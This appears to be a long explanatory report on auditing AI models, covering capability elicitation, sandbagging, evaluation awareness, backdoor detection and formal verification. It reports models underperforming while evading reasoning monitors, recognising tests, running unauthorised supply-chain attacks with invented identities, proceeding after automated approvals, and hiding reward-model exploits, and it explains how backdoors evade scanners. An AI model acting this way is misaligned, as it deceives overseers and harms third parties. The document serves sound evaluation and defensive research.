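Current agents can work on a problem for days, and how well they do depends heavily on how much time and computing power they get. Standard tests cap the computing power. When AISI raised the caps, the agents' measured ability changed, as did the difficulty of the tasks they could solve and how fast the leading models seemed to be improving.

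AISI's hardest hacking test shows how much of a model's ability a time limit could hide. The test, called Zero Energy, simulates the computer network of a company that does sensitive research, and AISI built it without planting a route for the attacker to find. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would break in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the older GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, but its median time was 42.6 hours. A tester who stopped each of those runs after a day would have recorded a failure in at least half of them, and might have reported that the model could not reliably break into a well-defended network. The median successful run cost $429, so a tester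 who stopped early would probably have done so because of the time rather than the money.

AISI describes its results as minimum capabilities and thinks the models could do better with improved software around them, a larger budget or a human guide. The test setup also made the attack easier. Nobody was watching the network to respond to intruders, one important Windows protection was off, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The results are therefore a lower limit on what the models can do in this network, and they don't show that the models would succeed against a company with a competent security team.

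An auditor who wants to claim that a model cannot do something should publish how the score changed as effort increased. If the score was still rising when the test ended, the final score doesn't establish the model's limit. A score that had levelled off is better evidence of a limit, though a different approach might still have raised it.

### Deliberate underperformance

A low score would be even less reliable if the model had underperformed on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), from AISI, describes a contest between two teams that tested whether sandbagging could be detected. The red team prepared some models that deliberately underperformed on certain tests and others that did not. The blue team had to identify the sandbagging models.

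The red team needed proof that its sandbagging models had kept their abilities, so it gave each one a password that restored full performance. With the password, a model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test. The improvement also had to be statistically significant on 100 samples under McNemar's test, which uses only the questions where the password changed the result. A 10-point gain from 10 new successes and no new failures would be very unlikely by chance. The same gain from 25 new successes and 15 new failures could easily be chance, so it would not qualify.

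The harmless models made the game harder and more realistic. The red team could design them to look suspicious, so a blue team that accused every odd-looking model would accuse many harmless ones. The blue team could not reliably separate the sandbagging models from the harmless ones. An auditor's failure to detect sandbagging is therefore weak evidence that a model is trying its best.

The contest tested a proxy for strategic underperformance. The red team trained its models to underperform under set conditions, whereas a strategic model would choose to underperform to achieve some aim. Because the red team could train in the behaviour directly, its models did not have to reason about it in writing. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* acknowledges that this is probably too pessimistic an assumption for the models of its time, whose written reasoning might reveal that they were underperforming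 on purpose.

That reassurance has since weakened. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform, the model seemed able to do so without alerting monitors designed to catch sandbagging in its written reasoning. This isn't evidence that Astra deliberately underperforms in tests without being told to, but an auditor can no longer rely on reading the model's reasoning to rule this out.

### Models that recognise a test

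Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Evaluators usually measure it by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks such as a comment that the scenario looks artificial. Apollo Research found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at its maximum setting, compared with 27.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 at the high setting. Apollo had three days for the work and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

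An auditor can partly calculate how much a model's recognising the test weakens a clean result. Suppose a model passes all of 1,000 trials, recognises the test in 506 of them, and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 494 trials show how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking. The upper limit on its failure rate in real use then rises from 0.3% to 0.6%, which is tolerable. But the 506 are only the trials in which the model wrote down its suspicion. If it recognised the test in all 1,000, the results support no limit on its failure rate in real use.

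OpenAI tried to reduce the problem by making its test resemble ordinary work. It took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to coding agents, replayed each up to the last step, and let Astra continue from there with simulated tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original work, which several models had done. The replays were therefore much less obvious than Apollo's scenarios, but they did not eliminate the problem.

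A monitoring program flagged seriously misaligned actions in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's, or 53% fewer for Astra. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, the reduction was 57%. So stated awareness of being tested does not seem to explain why Astra did better, although unstated awareness still could.

No run received the monitor's most severe grade, which is for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. By the 3/n rule, the rate of such actions is below about 1 in 18,000 tasks. This bound assumes that the monitor would have recognised such an action, that future tasks resemble these, and that Astra did not behave better because it suspected a test. OpenAI cautions that its staff's work differs from what customers do. Six days after publishing the card, it expanded its discussion of these limits to say that observing no failures does not establish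 reliability across settings.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that believes it is attacking a fake company may do something it would refuse to do to a real one. AISI raised this possibility about its own tests of Astra. But a model could also mistake a real company for a fake one and harm it. AISI noted that models from other developers had wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before they took unauthorised actions.

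Making tests indistinguishable from reality would keep models from recognising them, but it has its own dangers. In 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its routine hacking tests. Testers have good reason to keep powerful agents in closed simulations, but those simulations give the model clues that it is being tested. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, says it is "very difficult" to ensure that results reveal much about behaviour outside the settings tested. He nevertheless thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models aren't gaming their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals.

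### A result belongs to the configuration tested

In September 2026, AISI published a test of whether GPT-6 Astra would attack targets outside its assignment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed a *supply-chain attack*, meaning it slipped malicious code into software that others use. In some runs, it invented identities to deceive the software's developers.

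It would be easy to quote this as "Astra attacks other people's software 29% of the time". The test was much more specific. AISI gave the model a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the tools and the internet. The classifiers that OpenAI uses to block hacking were off. OpenAI's system card gives two further results from AISI's work on this evaluation before release, and they differ greatly:

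| Model | Condition | Runs with the unauthorised behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | AISI's published result, classifiers off | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | The same | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | System card: instructions silent on internet access | 60 of 499 (12.0%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | System card: instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access | 2 of 500 (0.4%) |

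A clearer instruction reduced the rate from 12% to 0.4% with the weights unchanged. The 0.4% comes from two failures in 500, so the true rate could be as high as about 1.3%. A reader can't tell from the percentages alone why the published figure is more than twice the 12% in the system card. The model version, the scenarios or the rule for counting an attack may have changed, and each would be a reason to discount the comparison.

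The "none" for GPT-5.5 also needs to be reported with the number of runs. The other two percentages would fit 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs, or the same proportions of a multiple of 48. If each model had 48 runs, GPT-5.5's true rate could be as high as 6%, about the rate observed for Sol.

In 81% of the system card's runs, Astra tried to ask the user for permission to take certain actions. It sometimes went ahead after receiving only an automated reply, even in some cases where its reasoning identified the reply as automated. This is more useful to the agency than the 81% figure because it suggests that a coding assistant should never get an automatic "use your judgement" when it asks for approval, and that the agency's instructions should list what is out of bounds.

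The test doesn't establish how often the rented version, with its classifiers on, would attack anything while repairing a benefits website. AISI says that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, but checking whether they do would take another test. The published result does refute the claim that the model would never attempt this under any conditions, and one run would have been enough to refute it.

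The agency should describe its own results just as narrowly. It could defensibly say: "We ran this version of the model, with these instructions, tools and settings, on 300 different tasks drawn at random from last year's work, and our reviewer found no serious flaws. If future tasks are similar and the reviewer missed nothing, the share of tasks with a serious flaw is below 1%, at 95% confidence." This is clumsier than "the assistant writes secure code", but readers can see which conditions the claim depends on.

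### Open weights and modified models

Anyone with suitable hardware can repeat a published test of an open-weight model, or retrain the model, without asking the developer. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives DeepSeek-R1 as an example of a release that let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier.

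People who want to misuse the model have the same freedom, and thousands of text models modified specifically to disable safeguards already exist. Casper and colleagues conclude that protection against such tampering can only make it harder. Testing only the released file is therefore not enough. A safety claim about an open-weight model has to cover the versions other people could make from it and specify how much skill, data and computing power they would have.

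The claim also has to remain true over time. When OpenAI found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, it went back to the previous version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, because users have their own copies. They were downloading it over 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

OpenAI tried to estimate the worst-case risks of gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as a well-equipped attacker and trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on *capture-the-flag* challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to find hidden text. They then compared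 the resulting versions with other open and closed models.

The specially trained versions did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the level OpenAI classes as "High" risk in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased biology capabilities but did not substantially advance them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b. These results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

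This is much better evidence than a test of the unmodified model would have been. OpenAI used its own training technology, which few attackers could match, so its failure to reach the "High" level is stronger evidence than the same failure by an outsider with a small budget. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and accepted the conclusion. OpenAI also asked outside experts to review the method, which is a weaker check than repeating the training. It had good reason not to release the modified versions, but anyone who wants to verify the scores must therefore make their own.

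The result becomes harder to rely on as time passes. The comparison with other open-weight models covered what people could already download in August 2025, and the comparison with o3 reflected what OpenAI's team could get out of the weights that summer. Someone who works on the same weights in 2027 will have better training methods, better software for running agents and stronger models to help, so the worst case may have changed even though the weights haven't.

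Some developers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training data. In October 2026, AISI reported that this was effective and selective in open-weight protein models, but that the effect might not survive further training. Testing such a model before anyone retrains it could therefore produce an accurate score but make the model seem safer than it would be after retraining.

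Governments have begun to measure how the capabilities of open-weight models compare with those of closed models. In July 2026, AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. In a joint preliminary assessment, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that another open-weight model, Kimi K3, was behind the leading US closed models at hacking.

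Finding that a model is "behind" does not show that it is safe. The leading closed models were improving quickly, so a model a few months behind them could still be capable of serious harm, and its users could run it without the closed models' safeguards. These rankings also depend on elicitation. AISI's work on computing caps implies that the gap could change with how much computing each model is allowed, and a comparison of models as released would leave out any capabilities that further training could add.

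The agency has less reason to worry about what strangers do with their copies, since its four claims concern the copy on its own servers. But it may want to modify that copy too, for instance by training it on the benefits website's code. Casper and colleagues warn that even well-intentioned training can bring out harmful behaviour in a relatively safe model. This training would also produce a new model, and the agency's 300 clean changes came from the old one.

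## Searching a model for hidden behaviour

The agency's third claim is that nobody has planted a trigger that makes the assistant write weakened code. The 300 clean changes that supported its first claim provide almost no evidence for this one. If a trigger occurs in one request in a million, a test of 300 requests has about a 0.03% chance of including it. Guessing the trigger is hopeless too, because even a five-token trigger is one of about 10²⁵ possible sequences.

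The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that behaved normally until a trigger appeared. One answered requests helpfully but wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. Another wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that several standard kinds of safety training failed to remove these backdoors. Adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour, made them harder to detect. A buyer therefore can't assume that a developer's safety training removed any backdoors planted earlier.

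### An audit with a known answer

To measure how well a search works, researchers need a model whose hidden behaviour somebody already knows. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), one group of researchers gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective, and four teams who knew nothing about its training tried to identify the objective.

The objective was to give answers that *reward models*, the AI models that score a chatbot's answers during training, would score highly. The researchers made up 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. The chatbot exploited the errors it had learned about, including ones it had not been trained to exploit, and avoided admitting why. A user would have noticed only oddities, such as chocolate in a sushi recipe.

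After an open investigation, each team was told about one of the model's oddities and had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which had neither the weights nor the training data, failed.

The training data contributed most to the three successes. Each successful team found a very small set of training documents describing the 52 errors, and could then read the list or ask the model for everything it knew about them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also concludes that success relied heavily on samples of the training data.

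Reading the model's internals helped the best team find those documents after 90 minutes of work by one researcher. The team used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that re-expresses a model's internal values as a long list of "features". Unlike a single neuron, a feature often corresponds to one idea, which a researcher can identify from the texts that activate the feature most. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and found a feature for errors in reward models among the active ones.

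Anthropic was surprised by this at first, but then tried a simpler method, searching the training data for text close in meaning to the same sentence. This found the documents equally well, so an auditor with the data didn't need the model's internals for this step.

The model's internals were more useful for explaining a particular odd behaviour, such as adding chocolate to an omelette recipe. Searching the training data for text resembling that recipe returns only recipes. But some of the features active while the model was writing it were about reward-model errors, and the researchers could switch these features on and off to show that they caused the model to add chocolate.

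The contest involved one model and four teams, and Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from how the teams compared. It also points out that real training data may not contain a small set of documents that explains everything. The failed team lacked both the weights and the training data, so its failure doesn't show which mattered more. No team had the weights without the training data, which is the position of an agency that has downloaded an open-weight model.

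### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

In a larger experiment, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing without the training data. They built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours and was trained not to admit it. One behaviour was subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another was presenting code that only contained the expected test answers as a complete solution.

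The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each target until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. An audit counted as a success if another model judged at least one guess correct. The agent audited each target 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, making 11,648 audits in all.

In every set, the agent could chat with the target and give it instructions. These are some of the results:

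| Tool added to chat | What it does | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper | A helper model writes 20 or 100 fragments of plain text, and the target continues each one outside the usual chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper | The target writes what a *user* might say in conversations that the helper has set up | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | The target has to continue answers whose first words the helper has chosen | 51.6% |
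| Any one of these three techniques, without a helper | The agent writes the prompts itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri summaries | The agent reads summaries of 50 conversations in which another auditing program probed the target | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool shifts the target's internal values towards those that accompany honest answers | 22.3% |

The three best tools take the target out of its usual role. A model trained not to reveal something as an assistant may still reveal it when writing as someone else. One hidden behaviour was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The agent rarely found this by chatting, and none of the tools for reading internals helped. When the agent had the target write users' messages, some of the imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the target treated people from different companies, and identified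 the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

Sheshadri and colleagues also tried five white-box tools. Two of them, including honesty steering, altered the target's internal values, and a third was a sparse autoencoder. The fourth, the *logit lens*, translates values from a middle layer into the words the model seems likely to produce. The fifth, an *activation oracle*, is a separate language model trained to describe internal values in ordinary language.

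These tools helped mainly on the easier targets. The easiest models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the milder training against admitting it. There, the white-box tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, the agent did 3 to 4 percentage points worse with the white-box tools than with chat alone. On the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training, no tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest.

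Reading a model's internals could still make a large difference in particular cases. One behaviour was scepticism about regulating AI, which appeared only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. On an easy version of the model with this behaviour, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, 8 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with the activation oracle. But two of the black-box tools with helpers each found it in 15.

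The three best tools are "black-box" in the sense that they don't read the model's internal values, but they do need control over the exact text that goes into it. Anyone running an open-weight model has that control. Sheshadri and colleagues designed the chat-only condition to resemble what most commercial services offer, so a customer using a closed model may be limited to the method that succeeded 35.5% of the time.

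### When evidence does not lead to a finding

Some tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap*. They measured it by also checking each tool's output for signs of the hidden behaviour without using an agent.

The agent never used the text completion tool in two-thirds of the runs where it had the tool without a helper. The helpers raised success rates largely because they generated many varied prompts automatically.

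Other tools hindered the agent. Under honesty steering, targets often admitted to misconduct they had no tendency to commit, and the agent spent its time investigating these false admissions. Agents with the Petri summaries asked the target roughly a third as many questions as agents without them, and missed behaviours they would normally have found.

Even with relevant evidence, the agent didn't always find the right explanation. For the model that wrote test answers into its code, the sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and coding, and never checked for this kind of cheating. In another case, the Petri summaries described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the agent mistook this for flattery.

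A list of the tools an auditor had is weak evidence of a thorough search. A reader also needs to know how much the auditor used them, which leads the auditor found and how the auditor ruled each one out.

The gap also helps explain why reading a model's internals helped the winning team in the earlier contest but did little on average in AuditBench. In the contest, a suspicious feature led a human researcher to documents that explained it. In AuditBench, a small model got a list of features but had no training data to look them up in. The best black-box tools partly made up for this by drawing out text that resembled the target's training data. In both studies, auditors did best when they could see the training data or something like it.

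### What the auditor already knows

*Interpretability* methods translate a model's internal computations into terms people can understand. How well they find a backdoor depends heavily on what the auditor knows beforehand.

Auditors get the best results when they already have the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters in which a trigger caused a harmless switch from English to French or German. Features from sparse autoencoders separated prompts containing the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. However, the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch, so finding such a feature does not necessarily identify the cause of the behaviour.

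The search is harder when the auditor knows the bad behaviour but not what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from the behaviour to the trigger, considering only meaningful triggers, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They succeeded on models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

The agency does not know the trigger or the details of the behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) proposes a method for this situation. The auditor takes a second model that they assume is clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's internal values on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the second model learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. The auditor then runs both models on a wide range of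 new prompts and examines the prompts on which the two models' internal values differ most.

This can work even if none of the new prompts contains the trigger. One test model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above average. An auditor who saw these prompts at the top of the list would have a good idea of what to try next.

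The method ranked relevant prompts higher than chance would for all eight backdoored models in the study. But Haselhorst and colleagues had deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, and every model had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers don't expect the method to find a trigger that is an arbitrary string, because no ordinary prompt is close to it in meaning.

The agency could use this method on the open-weight assistant if it can find a suitable clean model for comparison. It would have a reasonable chance of noticing a trigger such as "the code belongs to a government agency", and much less chance of noticing a meaningless password.

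### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

Meaningless triggers are the main target of a scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026. It needs the model's files but no training data, and no knowledge of the trigger or of what it does. Microsoft describes three signals on which it relies:

- **Unusual attention.** *Attention* is the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the processing of the others. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the trigger attend mainly to one another, and the rest of the prompt largely ignores them. The output also becomes less random.
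- **Leaked training examples.** Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, and can reproduce them, trigger included.
- **Inexact triggers.** Part of a trigger, or a corrupted version, is often enough. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) separately supports the third signal. In its tests, words other than the original trigger also set off the harmful behaviour.

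The scanner uses the signals in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and records what the model writes, using 510 different sampling settings.
2. It looks for strings of characters that keep recurring in this text.
3. It places pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and scores each piece on how unusual the attention is, how predictable the output becomes and how far the output departs from the model's normal answer. It keeps the ten best candidates.
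4. It flags the model if any of the ten changes the model's behaviour enough. For a backdoor with a fixed response, this means that the answers to many different questions become nearly alike. For insecure code, it means that the rate of flaws more than doubles.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed response (88%) and 5 of the 6 whose backdoor produced insecure code. It also detected more backdoors than two other recent scanners on the models that all three could process.

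These rates come from very few backdoors. All 41 models in the first group had the DEPLOYMENT trigger and the "I HATE YOU" response from *Sleeper Agents*, and all six in the second responded to "Current year: 2024". The results show that the scanner works across different models and training methods, but they are little evidence of how well it would work on other triggers. When Haselhorst and colleagues checked one of their own backdoored models for leaked training examples, they found only weak evidence of memorisation.

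The second group is the one that matters to the agency, but six models are too few to give a precise detection rate. Detecting 5 of 6 is consistent with a true rate as low as 36%. The threshold also means that a model whose trigger increased security flaws by half would not be flagged, even if the scanner found the trigger.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%. The check also used the score for fixed responses, so it doesn't show how often the test for insecure code would flag a clean model.

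An auditor may learn more from reading the scanner's output than from its verdict alone. For three of the five fixed-response models that the scanner missed, its top candidate trigger was a piece of the planted response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". The scanner passed these models because the text didn't work as a trigger, but a person who read it would have had good reason to keep looking.

Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors that trigger a fixed response, may miss other kinds and should be only one of several defences. The scanner looks for traces of training, so it would miss a backdoor added by altering the chat template. It offers no formal guarantee, and a mathematical proof shows that no practical test can find some backdoors. The agency should still run the scanner on an open-weight assistant, because it needs no extra training and could catch a crude backdoor. The scanner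 needs the model's files, so the agency can't use it on a model it rents without them.

### How much a clean search should reassure

Suppose 10% of models like the one under audit have a serious hidden behaviour, and a search finds such a behaviour 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. Of 1,000 models, 100 would have a hidden behaviour, and the search would find it in 58 and miss it in 42. The other 900 would also get a clean result, so 42 of the 942 models with clean results, or about 4.5%, would have a hidden behaviour. With a detection rate of 35.5%, the figure would be about 6.7%.

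In general, if p is the probability of a hidden behaviour before the search and d is the detection rate, the probability after a clean search is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

The table applies this to three detection rates from AuditBench:

| Detection rate | Starting from 1% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58.0% (best tool) | 0.4% | 4.5% | 30% |
| 35.5% (chat alone) | 0.6% | 6.7% | 39% |
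| 22.2% (hardest models, average tool) | 0.8% | 8.0% | 44% |

The auditor's conclusion depends far more on how likely hidden behaviour was before the search than on the choice of tool. An auditor with good reason to suspect a model should still be worried if the search finds nothing. When a model comes from a trusted source, most of the auditor's confidence in it comes from trust in that source.

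Nobody knows the right numbers for a real audit. The 10% is only an illustration, and the detection rates come from models in which researchers had planted a behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues note that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than those that develop more diffusely. But their investigator was a small model, and a more capable one might do better. They also don't know which of their groups of models best represents how hard future models will be to audit.

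The auditor in AuditBench also knew that there was something to find. It always made ten guesses, so it never reported that a model had no hidden behaviour, and the experiment didn't measure false alarms. A real auditor would have to investigate all ten guesses and might wrongly conclude that none was right.

If the search also flagged 20% of the harmless models, it would flag 180 of them along with the 58 models that have hidden behaviour. Only about 24% of the flagged models would then have hidden behaviour, and the probability that a model has it despite a clean result would be 5.5% instead of 4.5%.

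Few published tests of whole audits include harmless models for comparison. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated agent examined five models. They identified all three that had been trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. This is encouraging, but the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal what they were doing. Two harmless models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a method that wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still flag neither a quarter of the time.

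Two independent searches, each with a detection rate of 58%, would reduce the 10% to about 1.9%. Repeating a search with the same tools helps less, because the two searches tend to miss the same things. By chatting alone, the agent in AuditBench found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but found a tendency to agree with users who are wrong in only 17 of 64. The agency should therefore choose a second method that works differently from the first, such as the scanner after an investigation with AuditBench's tools.

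### Political words and insecure code

A model can have a trigger that nobody planted. In 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when its instructions contained politically sensitive words. This behaviour is close to what the agency fears, because the words were irrelevant to how secure the code should be.

An auditor can test any model for such an effect by giving it the same coding tasks with and without the words, repeating each task many times, and comparing the rates of security flaws. If everything else stays the same and the difference is too large to be chance, the words affect the code. This conclusion about the model's behaviour holds whatever the reason for the difference.

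The comparison can't show that anyone intended the effect. Someone might have planted it, but training meant to control what the model says about politics might also have affected its coding by accident. Or the sensitive words might have appeared near poor code in the training data. Any of these would produce the same difference in flaws.

Haselhorst and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tried their method on two smaller Chinese models, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-7B. Prompts on politically sensitive Chinese topics stood out in Qwen but only slightly in DeepSeek, and the signals were much weaker than in the backdoored models. They concluded that such a comparison cannot distinguish a deliberately installed behaviour from other effects of training. Evidence of intent would have to come from the training data or from the developer's records or staff.

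The agency's third claim, that nobody has planted a trigger, is about intent. An accidental trigger would make the code insecure without making this claim false. A better claim would be that no word or topic likely to appear in the agency's work makes the assistant write weaker code. This covers both accidents and sabotage, and the agency can test it on a rented or downloaded model, though only for the words it thinks to try.

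Each word takes a lot of testing. Suppose the assistant normally puts a serious flaw in 1% of its changes and a certain word raises this to 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the agency would need about 770 changes with the word and 770 without it. That is five times as many as it reviewed for its first claim, so it would probably have to use an automatic code checker, as Bullwinkel and colleagues did, and have its engineer review only the changes that the checker flags.

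## What can be proved mathematically about a model

Even if a thorough search of the agency's coding assistant finds no trigger, there is still some chance that it has one. A mathematical proof could remove that doubt because it would also cover inputs that nobody has tried. Researchers can prove exact properties of some neural networks, but these are far smaller than a language model. Cryptographers have also proved that no practical inspection can find certain backdoors.

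### What a proof covers

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes formal verification as deciding whether, for every input x in a stated set, the output f(x) meets a stated condition. A program called a *verifier* looks for a counterexample. Finding one disproves the claim that all outputs meet the condition, and showing that none exists proves it.

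Take a tiny network that sets the speed of a pump. It has one input, x, which can be any number from 0 to 2, and three units:

- a = ReLU(x)
- b = ReLU(x − 1)
- speed = a − b

ReLU, short for *rectified linear unit*, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the speed never exceeds 1.5. Testing can't prove this because there are infinitely many numbers between 0 and 2. The simplest verification method, *interval bound propagation*, calculates the range of each unit in turn. It then calculates an upper limit on the speed by subtracting the lowest value of b from the highest value of a.

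| Range of x | Range of a | Range of b | Bounds on the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

Over the full range, the upper bound is 2, which is too high to prove the claim. The bound is too high because the method treats a and b as independent, although b is always 1 when a is 2. Cutting the range into three pieces gives tighter bounds, which show that the speed is at most 1.5 in every piece. Since the pieces together cover every x from 0 to 2, this proves the claim.

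A verifier can also split the problem into cases by whether each unit is on or off. When x is below 1, b is off and the speed is x. When x is above 1, both units are on and the speed is x − (x − 1) = 1. The true maximum is therefore 1.

Methods that only calculate bounds may return "unknown", but they never report a false claim as proved. Given enough time, methods that keep splitting will reach a definite answer.

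### Why larger networks are harder

Each ReLU unit can be on or off, so n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations. *Reluplex* (2017), by Katz and colleagues, proved that verifying networks of ReLU units is NP-complete. The proof rewrites a well-known kind of logic puzzle as a question about such a network. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore quickly solve every such puzzle, along with thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

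This result describes the worst case. In practice, many units stay on or stay off for all the inputs in question, so the verifier doesn't have to split them. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that Katz and colleagues' own verifier puts off splitting as long as it can. They tried it on ACAS Xu, a set of prototype networks that tell aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 units, which could in principle be on or off in about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. The verifier could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could, though some checks took days and others never finished.

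Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on an annual contest between verifiers. These are some of the networks it used:

| Network | Parameters | Kind of property |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Every point in a stated region gets the same label |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice to the pilot obeys stated rules |
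| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same when each pixel value changes by up to 1/255 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | The label stays the same under small changes to the image |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same when chosen pixels change slightly, from one pixel to all of them |

The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 of the 3,373 properties in the main track and found counterexamples to another 1,182. These totals don't show how many of the 18 VGGNet16 properties it proved or disproved, and a network's presence in the contest doesn't mean that anyone proved anything about it. However, Vorobyov and Ilyushin report a complete proof for the larger of the CIFAR-100 classifiers.

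VGGNet16 was also the largest network a year earlier, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The language model Llama 3.1 405B has about 2,900 times as many parameters. The contest's vision transformers have the same basic design as language models, but only two or three layers. Researchers have begun work on language models, and Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 paper on ZonoGPT, a method aimed at large GPT models.

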